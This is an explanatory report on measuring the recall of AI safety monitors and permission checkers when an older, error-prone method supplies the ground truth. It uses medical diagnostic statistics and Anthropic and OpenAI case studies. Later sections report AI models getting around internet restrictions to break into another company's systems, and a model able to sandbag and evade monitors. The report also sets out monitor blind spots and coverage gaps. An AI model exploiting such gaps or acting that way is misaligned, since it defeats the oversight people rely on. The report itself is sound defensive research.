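# Benchmarking new AI safety monitors when an earlier method supplies the ground truth

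## What safety monitors replace, and how they are scored

An AI safety monitor is any system or person that inspects an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags or blocks the dangerous ones. Many monitors have been people, but people are slow, expensive and inattentive when the same question keeps coming up, so AI companies now give much of the work to automated monitors, usually language models with written instructions. Before switching, a company normally benchmarks the new monitor by running it on a collection of cases and comparing its verdicts with the correct answers, which engineers call the ground truth. These answers often come from the older method that the new monitor is about to replace, so the ground truth includes that method's mistakes.

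### Three kinds of oversight

Misuse classifiers are the most familiar kind of safety monitor. They label a user's request or a model's reply as harmful or harmless, so that a chatbot can decline to help with a weapon, for example. They replace human moderators, lists of forbidden words, or earlier classifiers.

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. In manual red-teaming, specialists write hostile prompts, read the replies and note which ones are dangerous. Automated red-teaming replaces the specialists with two language models, one that writes the prompts and another, the judge, that classifies each reply as harmful or harmless. The judge's verdicts are the ones that need checking, because a dangerous reply that the judge labels safe is recorded as a failed attack.

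The remaining kind of monitor watches AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using tools to run commands, edit files and open web pages. A behaviour monitor reads the record of what an agent did and flags misconduct, which an engineer would otherwise do by reading logs. A permission checker approves or blocks an action before it runs, in place of a person who would have clicked "approve". This report uses two permission checkers as running examples, auto mode in Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) and Auto-review in Codex (OpenAI's coding agent). They suit this because their makers have described them in detail and the method they replace is simple.

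### Auto mode in Claude Code

In its manual setting, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a second language model, called the classifier, decides instead of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature in March as a research preview, and in August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

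Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, describes a fixed order of checks. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, and a rule that allows or denies the action generally decides the outcome. It then allows read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, except in a few protected locations. The rest, mainly shell commands and network operations, goes to the classifier. Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command, because it would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

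Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier's two stages. The first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions it clears are allowed to run. When it flags an action, the second stage takes the same input and can reason step by step before giving the final verdict. This design saves money on the many harmless actions and removes most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets a few more dangerous actions through.

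Under its instructions, the classifier compares the action with a list of forbidden kinds of action, then with a list of exceptions, then with what the user asked for. The instructions define consent narrowly, so "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and does not authorise anything. In a case that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a user told the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block the deletion, because the job might belong to somebody else.

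The classifier's input is deliberately limited to the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (the actual commands, excluding simple lookups) and the contents of CLAUDE.md, a file of the user's standing instructions. Claude Code adds a note on the state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved changes. The input omits the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also omits tool output, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page or file that the agent opens, which is called prompt injection. A separate filter scans that output before the agent reads it. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent acts on "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

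After a block, the agent receives a refusal and tries another route. The user can find the blocked action in a list and manually approve a retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In runs with no user to ask, the blocked action does not run and the agent keeps working, whereas an earlier version shut down the whole process.

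### Auto-review in Codex

Codex runs its agent in a sandbox, in which the operating system limits where the agent may write and whether it may use the network. The agent can work within these limits without asking, but it must request approval to go beyond them. Auto-review sends those requests to a separate reviewer agent instead of to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes the feature as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The sandbox limits and the actions that require approval stay the same.

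Those occasions are a small part of what the agent does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and got no review. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which refused 7.

The reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026, has more information than the classifier in auto mode. It sees the exact request and a shortened transcript containing the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, and the relevant tool calls and their outputs, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, though it rarely does. The reviewer then weighs the risk of the action against the user's authorisation, on a scale that OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed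 when the policy allows them. A high-risk action can proceed only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it. The policy forbids critical-risk actions. If the review fails or times out, the action does not run.

When the reviewer refuses an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must then find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. In the snapshot, the agent found a safer way after four of the seven refusals and asked the user after the other three. The agent's turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. The user can override a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer may refuse the retry too. These were the rules in spring 2026. Anthropic noted that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by early August.

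### Hits, misses and false alarms

A monitor's verdict on a case has four possible outcomes. The monitor can flag a dangerous case (a hit) or let it through (a miss), and it can flag a harmless case (a false alarm) or let it through (a correct pass). The invented numbers below describe a monitor that checks 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
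| Monitor flags | 40 (hits) | 199 (false alarms) | 239 |
| Monitor lets through | 10 (misses) | 9,751 (correct passes) | 9,761 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of dangerous cases that the monitor catches: 40 / 50 = 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of dangerous cases that it lets through: 10 / 50 = 20%. Recall and miss rate always add up to 100%.
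- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags: 199 / 9,950 = 2%.
- Precision is the share of its flags that are right: 40 / 239, or about 17%.

Precision is poor here despite the low false-alarm rate, because harmless actions outnumber dangerous ones by about 200 to 1. The 2% of harmless actions that the monitor flags therefore far outnumber the 80% of dangerous actions that it catches. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is even less informative when danger is rare. This monitor is right in 97.9% of cases, but one that never flagged anything would be right in 99.5%.

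These rates also go by other names. Doctors call recall "sensitivity" and use "specificity" for 100% minus the false-alarm rate. In its tests of auto mode, Anthropic calls the miss rate the false-negative rate and the false-alarm rate the false-positive rate. All four rates depend on knowing which cases are dangerous.

### Accuracy and agreement

Manufacturers of medical tests have the same difficulty. A company with a new test for an infection may have little to compare it with except a test that laboratories already use, which also makes mistakes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews such products, and its non-binding *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) distinguishes two kinds of benchmark.

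A reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether a condition is present. It can combine several tests with clinical follow-up, but it does not use the new test's result. The FDA accepts that the choice of best method depends on opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators, and that even an established standard can be wrong for a noticeable share of patients. It calls any other method used for comparison a "non-reference standard".

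The choice of benchmark governs what the manufacturer should report. With a reference standard, it can estimate sensitivity and specificity. If the standard is too impractical to use on everyone, the FDA suggests using it on a subset and correcting the estimates. If there is no standard, an expert panel may be able to construct one, independently of the new test's results. When that too is impossible, the manufacturer has only the comparator, and it should stop speaking of sensitivity and specificity. It reports two other figures:

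- Positive percent agreement is the share of the comparator's positives that the new test also calls positive.
- Negative percent agreement is the share of the comparator's negatives that the new test also calls negative.

The arithmetic is the same, but the names change. "Two tests could agree and both be wrong," so the figures no longer measure how often the new test is right.

One published figure for Auto-review is in effect a negative percent agreement. Trębacz and colleagues ran the reviewer on requests that users inside OpenAI had already approved, and it approved 99.1% of them. They reasonably present this as a measure of usability and test safety separately on synthetic cases. The figure would be misleading as a safety score because it rises when the reviewer approves a dangerous request that a tired user had also approved.

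The FDA gives an example in which 220 people take both a new test and a comparator. The new test is positive for 40 of the 44 people who test positive on the comparator, so positive agreement is 90.9%. It is negative for 171 of the 176 who test negative on the comparator, so negative agreement is 97.2%. A reference standard then establishes that 51 of the 220 have the condition. The two tests agree on 211 people but are both wrong about 7 of them, including 6 who have the condition but test negative on both. The new test detects 44 of the 51 people with the condition, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%.

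Agreement has two further weaknesses that matter when danger is rare. First, a high overall figure can hide poor agreement on the positives. In a second FDA example, with 572 people, the two tests agree 96.5% of the time, yet the new test picks up only 40 of the comparator's 59 positives. Second, agreement shifts with the mix of cases. When the FDA quadruples the number of people without the condition in its first example, leaving both tests unchanged, positive agreement drops from 90.9% to 76.8%. The comparator wrongly flags some of the added healthy people, and the new test correctly clears most of those, which counts as disagreement. An agreement figure from a test set rich in dangerous cases is therefore a poor guide to agreement on live traffic, where such cases are scarce.

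### Blind spots and shared misses

The six people in the FDA's example whom both tests wrongly cleared are shared misses. For a safety monitor, a shared miss is a dangerous case that both the new monitor and the comparator let through. Some shared misses happen by chance, because two imperfect methods will occasionally fail on the same case. Others come from a blind spot, a kind of dangerous case that a method systematically misses.

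Auto-review never reviews harmful actions that the agent can take without leaving the sandbox, because those actions don't require approval. Trębacz and colleagues list this among the system's limits. The user who used to approve requests didn't review these actions either, since Auto-review receives only requests that would have gone to that user. A benchmark built from past approval requests therefore contains no examples of them, and collecting more requests would not help. The FDA similarly notes that enlarging a patient study does not by itself reduce bias.

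If the old method supplies the answers, a miss shared by both methods counts as a correct result for the new one. In the FDA's comparison of the two tests, this happened with six of the 171 people whom both tests cleared. Those misses came to light only because a third method examined everybody, including the people on whom the first two tests agreed.

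## How the old method's errors distort the new monitor's score

When an earlier method supplies the ground truth, its errors can raise or lower the new monitor's score. If the two methods err independently, a good monitor looks worse than it is, because its correct answers are counted as errors whenever the earlier method is wrong. If they tend to make the same errors, the new monitor can look better than it is. Medical researchers call the gap between apparent and true accuracy "gold standard bias", and *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) cites work on it from as early as 1980.

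### A formula for measured recall

A company that takes the comparator's verdicts for the truth will count how many of the comparator's flags the new monitor also raises, and report the result as recall. The figure is really positive agreement. Seven quantities determine this measured recall:

- d is the share of all cases that are dangerous.
- R and F are the comparator's recall and false-alarm rate.
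- r and f are the new monitor's recall and false-alarm rate.
- c₁ is the covariance of the two methods' verdicts on dangerous cases.
- c₂ is the covariance of their verdicts on harmless cases.

The covariance c₁ is the share of dangerous cases that both methods catch, minus the share they would both catch if their errors were unrelated. Suppose the comparator catches 80% of dangerous cases and the new monitor catches 90%. If their errors are unrelated, both will catch 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the cases, and both will miss 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. If the share that both catch is actually 76%, c₁ is 0.04. Each method's recall is unchanged, so the share that both miss must also rise by four points, from 2% to 6%. On harmless cases, c₂ is positive when the two methods raise the same false alarms more often than they would by chance.

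The formula takes three steps. The comparator flags dR + (1 − d)F of all cases, where dR is its hits and (1 − d)F its false alarms. Among the dangerous cases, both methods flag a share rR + c₁, which is d(rR + c₁) of all cases. Among the harmless ones, both flag a share fF + c₂, which is (1 − d)(fF + c₂) of all cases. Dividing the cases that both flag by the cases that the comparator flags gives:

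measured recall = [d(rR + c₁) + (1 − d)(fF + c₂)] / [dR + (1 − d)F]

Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive this result for medical tests. They also show how far it lies from the true value, which is easier to see after some rearranging. If w is the share of the comparator's flags that are false alarms, then:

measured recall = r − w(r − f) + [dc₁ + (1 − d)c₂] / [dR + (1 − d)F]

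The first term, r, is the true recall the company wants to know. The second term, w(r − f), lowers the score of any monitor that flags dangerous cases at a higher rate than harmless ones. It is zero only if the comparator never raises a false alarm or if every case in the test is dangerous. The last term is the effect of shared errors. It usually raises the score, but it can be negative, because the two methods may specialise in different kinds of danger and so overlap less than they would by chance.

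### A good monitor that looks bad

If the two methods' errors are independent, both covariances are zero, and measured recall is a weighted average of the new monitor's recall and its false-alarm rate. Recall is weighted by the share of the old method's flags that are right, and the false-alarm rate by the share that are wrong. When danger is rare, most of those flags may be wrong, so the false-alarm rate may get most of the weight.

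In a hypothetical set of a million cases, 1% are dangerous. The old method catches 80% of the dangerous cases and the new monitor catches 90%. Each wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Comparator flags | 8,000 | 9,900 | 17,900 |
| New monitor flags them too | 7,200 | 99 | 7,299 |

The new monitor catches 90% of the dangerous cases and is better than the comparator, but its measured recall is 7,299 / 17,900, or about 41%. More than half of the comparator's flags are false alarms. The new monitor correctly does not flag nearly all of those cases, and the benchmark counts each one as a miss.

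A perfect monitor would score only 8,000 / 17,900, or 45%, because it would agree with the comparator's hits but none of its false alarms. A perfect monitor's score therefore equals the comparator's precision. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation* (Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect in a simulation of medical imaging software, where the labels came from a language model that reads radiologists' reports. When 10% of cases had disease, and the labels included every true case but also wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as ill, a flawless system appeared to detect only about 53% of the disease.

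The score also depends on how common dangerous cases are, as in the FDA's patient example. If 10% of the million cases were dangerous, the same new monitor's measured recall would be 81%. If 0.1% were dangerous, it would be 7.6%. Foody (2023) points out in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that recall is unaffected by the mix of cases only when the answer key is perfect, but engineers often treat it as a fixed property of a monitor.

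The old method's errors also distort the false-alarm rate, though less. In the example, the new monitor catches 1,800 dangerous cases that the old method missed, and the benchmark counts each one as a false alarm. The measured false-alarm rate is therefore 1.18% instead of 1%. An engineer would hardly notice the difference, but about one in six of the apparent false alarms is a dangerous case that the new monitor correctly caught.

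The same problem arises in testing for campylobacter, a bacterium that causes food poisoning. The usual test is to grow the bacteria from a stool sample, but they are fragile and may not grow after too long in ordinary air, so the test misses some infections. Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018), in *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, compared this culture method with four faster tests on samples from 623 patients in Bordeaux and Lyon. They used a statistical model to infer who was infected from all five results. They estimated that culture caught only 82% of infections, while two of the faster tests caught over 97% and were right about more than 97% of uninfected patients. All four faster tests looked worse when scored against culture, partly because infections that culture had missed counted as their false positives. Since the model only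 estimates who was infected, the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the bias.

A low score against an old method is therefore ambiguous. According to the FDA's guidance, agreement will be poor if the new test is better than the comparator, and also if the comparator is fairly accurate and the new test is not. The table of agreements and disagreements is not enough to tell which is true.

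### A monitor that looks better than it is

In the example, both methods can also err on the same cases. In the rows below, each method is as accurate as before, and only the amount of this overlap changes.

| Errors in common | Dangerous cases both flag | Harmless cases both flag | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 7,200 | 99 | 41% |
| As many misses as possible | 8,000 | 99 | 45% |
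| Halfway to the maximum, for misses and false alarms | 7,600 | 5,000 | 70% |
| As many false alarms as possible | 7,200 | 9,900 | 96% |
| As many misses and false alarms as possible | 8,000 | 9,900 | 100% |

The new monitor's true recall is 90% in every row. Measured recall is higher than that only in the last two rows, and in both the excess comes from false alarms the monitor shares with the comparator. The comparator's false alarms outnumber its hits, so a monitor that repeats them matches most of the cases the comparator flagged. For example, if a new permission checker and the comparator both blocked every harmless command containing the word "delete", the new checker's measured recall would rise even though it caught no more dangerous commands.

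The limits in the table follow from the fact that the number of cases both methods catch cannot exceed the number the weaker one catches. So c₁ can be at most the smaller recall minus the product of the two recalls. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) uses this limit for infected patients and a matching one for healthy patients. Chavoshi and colleagues calculated best and worst cases in a similar way. For a system that truly detects 95% of cases of a disease present in 10% of patients, the measured detection rate could vary by up to 37 percentage points, depending only on how the system's errors overlapped with those of the answer key.

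Shared misses distort the new monitor's score more when the old method rarely raises false alarms. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that assumes blood culture finds only half of typhoid infections but is never wrong when it is positive. A hypothetical new test detects 80% of infections. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test scores exactly 80% against blood culture, because blood culture has no false positives to lower the score. If the tests tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test scores 96%, because blood culture also misses many of the infections the new test misses, and these are left out of the calculation.

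Storey and colleagues also scored the same new test against a second imaginary comparator, which is right about 85% of infected patients and 85% of healthy ones. If the two tests' errors are independent, the new test's measured sensitivity is 51%. If the errors are strongly correlated, at 0.7, it is 79%, which is almost the true figure, but only because two biases nearly cancel out. In that case, the new test's measured false-positive rate is under 2%, although the true rate is 10%. A monitor's measured recall can therefore be plausible even when other figures from the same benchmark are wrong.

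Foody simulates a more extreme case, in which the classifier is no better than a coin toss. The answer key is wrong about 30% of cases, and the classifier makes every one of those errors too. When half the cases are positive, the classifier's apparent recall is 80%.

Shared errors can therefore reverse the ranking of two monitors. In the million-case example, a monitor that exactly copies the comparator would catch 80% of dangerous cases but have a measured recall of 100%. A second monitor that catches 90%, with errors independent of the comparator's, would have a measured recall of 41%.

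### Correcting the score

If earlier research has established the comparator's error rates, you can invert the formula to estimate the new monitor's true score. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, tested two such corrections on simulated and real data. The correction proposed by Staquet and colleagues was more accurate. It in effect subtracts the flags expected from the comparator's false-alarm rate alone.

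In the million-case example, that rate is 1%. A comparator that flagged 1% of cases at random would flag 10,000, including 189 of the 18,900 cases the new monitor flagged. Subtracting 10,000 from the comparator's 17,900 flags leaves 7,900, and subtracting 189 from the 7,299 shared flags leaves 7,110. The corrected recall is 7,110 / 7,900, or 90%, which equals the true recall.

This correction works only because the example assumes independent errors. If the two methods' errors coincide halfway to the maximum, as in the middle row of the table above, they share about 12,600 flags, and the same correction gives an impossible recall of 157%. When danger is rare, the correction is also sensitive to small mistakes in its assumptions. Even with independent errors, assuming that the comparator's false-alarm rate is 1.5% when it is actually 1% gives a corrected recall of 242%. In simulations, Umemneku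 Chikere and colleagues also found that the corrections failed when the tests shared errors to any great extent, and that Staquet's correction could give values below 0% or above 100% when fewer than a tenth of patients had the disease.

Analysts can recognize an impossible value as an error, but they may miss a wrong value that is plausible. The choice of correction can also change the result substantially. In a real dataset on precancerous lesions, Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report an uncorrected sensitivity of 65% for the new test. Staquet's correction raised it to 89%, while the other correction lowered it to 50%.

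Researchers have proposed similar corrections for language models that act as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. This judge scores a weak model too high, because it accepts many of the model's wrong answers, and scores a strong model too low. The paper proposes having people label a sample of the answers, using those labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, and adjusting the score accordingly.

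The remedy assumes the people's labels are correct. If they are not, the judge's estimated error rates measure its agreement with people rather than its accuracy, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes. If the people's error rates are known, a further correction is possible, but it again requires that the judge and the people make errors independently of each other.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

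A study Anthropic published in August 2026 lets us see these effects with real reviewers. Before making auto mode the default, the company wanted to know whether it was at least as safe as a user clicking through approval requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also checked how auto mode handled the same commands.

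Each of these commands was a planted case, meaning that the testers' employer put the danger there and so knew the correct answer without relying on the testers or auto mode. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and auto mode blocked 937 (89.0%). Auto mode alone blocked 800, and the testers alone blocked 6. By subtraction, both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
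|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic scored both against the planted answer. Suppose instead that nobody knew which commands were dangerous, and a company tested auto mode against a log of the testers' decisions. The right-hand column below shows the results re-scored as if the testers had always been correct. The re-scoring is this report's own calculation, not Anthropic's.

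| | Planted answer as the truth | Testers' verdicts as the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Commands that count as dangerous | 1,053 | 143 |
| Auto mode's hits | 937 | 137 |
| Auto mode's misses | 116 | 6 |
| Auto mode's miss rate | 11.0% | 4.2% |
| Auto mode's false alarms | 0 | 800 |
| Auto mode's correct approvals | 0 | 110 |

Auto mode's miss rate falls from 11.0% to 4.2% because the testers also approved 110 of the 116 commands it missed, so those now count as correct approvals. The usual 95% confidence interval for the re-scored rate runs from about 2% to 9%. This already excludes the true rate of 11.0%, and more testers would only narrow the interval.

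The formula accounts for the difference. Every planted command was dangerous, so false alarms could not lower the score, and only shared errors could distort it. If the testers and auto mode had erred independently, both would have blocked about 127 of the same commands. They actually blocked 137, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The covariance is only 0.009, but the formula divides it by the testers' recall, so a low recall magnifies even a slight overlap in errors. Here the testers' recall was 0.136, which adds 6.8 points to auto mode's true recall of 89.0%, for a measured recall of 95.8%.

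Auto mode's 800 extra catches also count as false alarms. It appears to block 88% of the commands it should have allowed (800 of 910), and only 15% of its blocks appear justified. An engineer who trusted these numbers would conclude that auto mode misses very little and interrupts far too often, and would make it more permissive. A monitor that reproduced the testers' verdicts exactly would get a perfect score while letting 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through.

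A benchmark built from real approval requests would look less alarming, because it would contain many harmless commands. Auto mode would correctly allow most of these, so the wrongly counted false alarms would be a much smaller share of the total. But the reviewers would also block some harmless commands by mistake, and auto mode's measured recall would fall whenever it allowed one of these. We can't tell from the study how large this effect would be, because its planted commands were all dangerous and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for it. In ordinary use, nobody would know how many misses the two methods shared, although statisticians can sometimes estimate the number from the other three cells.

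The study's figures have other limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer working on a company's database. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. An answer key made from late-session verdicts would therefore miss even more of the dangerous commands.

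Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the results don't show whether a miss was due to an inattentive tester or a command that was hard to recognise. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the 89% may not apply to subtler harm.

Finally, Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but stressed that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also asked for more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. These limits affect how far the 13.6% and the 89.0% apply to real users, but not the gap between the two miss rates, 11.0% and 4.2%, because both rates come from the same 1,053 pairs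 of verdicts.

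## Cases that nobody checks because no method flagged them

Anthropic could count auto mode's misses in the tester study because the study used planted cases. In live use, nobody knows in advance which cases are dangerous, and people usually examine only the few that some method has flagged. They count all the others as harmless without checking them.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, estimate from Anthropic's published figures that its monitors scan 50 to 100 million transcripts of AI agent sessions each week on the company's most-used internal platform. The monitors flag about 100,000 of these, automated filters narrow them down, and people read about 50. People therefore read about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most one in a million overall.

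### Verification bias

Cancer screening has the same problem. A biopsy is the reference standard for many cancers, but doctors seldom take one from a patient whose scan looks normal. If researchers calculate the scan's accuracy only from patients who had a biopsy, their estimate has what statisticians call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) illustrates this with 500 imaginary patients.

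| | Patients | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer | Biopsy found none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 | 35 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, so its sensitivity (recall) seems to be 91%. It was normal for only 35 of the 60 patients without cancer, so its specificity seems to be 58%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the calculation leaves out most of the cancers the scan missed.

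The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales the biopsy results in each row up to all the patients in that row. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, which suggests about 67 cancers among all 100 such patients. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, which suggests 50 among all 400. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. Its corrected specificity is 91%. The scan had looked sensitive but prone to false alarms, but the corrected figures show that it misses many cancers and raises few false alarms.

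For a safety monitor, the same correction is:

corrected recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁ is the number of cases the monitor flagged and n₀ is the number it let through. Among the checked cases, p₁ is the share of flagged cases that were dangerous, and p₀ is the share of unflagged cases that were dangerous. If reviewers check only flagged cases, they have no data on p₀. Counting every unflagged case as harmless means setting p₀ to zero, which gives a recall of 100% for any monitor that catches at least one dangerous case.

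### What the correction needs

The correction works only if the checked cases in each group are typical of the unchecked ones. The decision to check a case may depend on the monitor's verdict, but among cases with the same verdict it must not depend on whether the case is dangerous. Statisticians call this condition "missing at random". In the scan example, doctors might have checked the 40 patients with normal scans because they had worrying symptoms. Cancer would then be more common among them than among the other 360, and the corrected sensitivity of 57% would be too low.

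Reviewers of AI agents could easily break this condition. If they open an unflagged session only when something visibly went wrong, their sample will contain too many obvious failures and miss all the failures that left no visible sign.

The correction also needs some checked cases in every group. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extended it to a prostate cancer study in which 403 men each took three screening tests. Doctors advised a biopsy if any test was positive. Of the men who were negative on all three, 220 had no biopsy and one did, because software had found a lesion on his scan. The formula applies that one result to the other 220, so it estimates that either all of them had cancer or none did. Day and colleagues repeat earlier advice to give the reference test to a random sample of people who test negative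 on every screening test.

Even when the condition holds, the corrected figure is unstable if the checks find very few misses. In the 500-patient example, Cronin and Vickers kept the number of biopsies after a normal scan at 40 and varied how many found cancer. The corrected sensitivity was 77% with two cancers, 87% with one, and 100% with none. They also re-examined a published study that had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%.

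Large studies have this problem too. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme with 5,000 participants, a tenth of whom had the reference test. They found that the corrected accuracy estimate was about as imprecise as one from a study in which all 100 participants had the test.

### OpenAI's monitor and the employees' reports

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The behaviour monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking and read the full record of each session, including the agent's hidden reasoning. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief New Zealand, it had covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were red-teaming the system. The monitor also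 flagged every session that employees had reported through internal channels, as well as others they had not reported.

This is good evidence that the monitor finds more misconduct than employees find by chance, but weak evidence about its recall. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 report from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that matching the employees "tells us little" if they notice only obvious misbehaviour.

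Suppose agents misbehave in 1,000 sessions. Employees report the 20 most blatant, and the monitor flags those 20 and 300 of the others. The monitor catches every reported case and finds 16 times as many cases as the employees, but its recall is only 32%. The other 680 sessions appear nowhere in the results, because neither the employees nor the monitor flagged them.

An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor answered a similar objection in an online discussion, where someone had asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that an agent would first have to think of such an attack, and that the monitor would probably detect this in the agent's written reasoning, which the models seemed unable to control. The researcher also called red-teaming the monitor a high priority.

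That reply was reasonable for the models of the time, but it covers only deliberate evasion. An agent can also cause harm that the monitor doesn't recognise, without planning to hide it. Its premise about reasoning has weakened too. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's later model Astra is better at controlling its written reasoning than GPT-5.6. When instructed to, Astra can deliberately underperform on tests and evade even monitors built to detect this.

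A monitor also cannot flag a case if it isn't running. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic. In 2026, however, internal OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock and colleagues explain that the monitoring system did not identify the incident because the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests involved. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to cover such tests. A coverage figure for one kind of activity, such as coding, can be accurate and still leave out the activity in which the harm occurs.

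### Misses further down the line

After a method flags a case, filters and reviewers decide which flags deserve attention, and each step works only on what the previous step passed on. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same arrangement in medicine. If the first test in a sequence wrongly clears a patient, the patient never gets the second test, however good it is.

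The recall of the whole sequence is the product of the recalls at each step, measured only on the dangerous cases that reach that step. In a hypothetical example, a monitor catches 80% of dangerous sessions, the filters keep 90% of those, and reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous sessions they read, so the sequence catches 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 65%. The later steps deserve attention in practice because Anthropic's filters remove about 99.95% of flagged transcripts before a person reads them.

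Anthropic and OpenAI test their monitors with synthetic attacks, transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a misaligned agent might take. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review steps, and that it sometimes changes the filters without measuring the effect on recall.

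GovAI wants companies to publish the share of activity they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It adds that these figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws across all agent activity, including activity that monitors don't cover, and reporting how many get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

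### Flagged sessions in Claude Code

Alongside its study with paid testers, Anthropic compared auto mode with manual approval in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

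Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested. The result agrees with the study of planted commands and has the advantage of coming from people's actual work.

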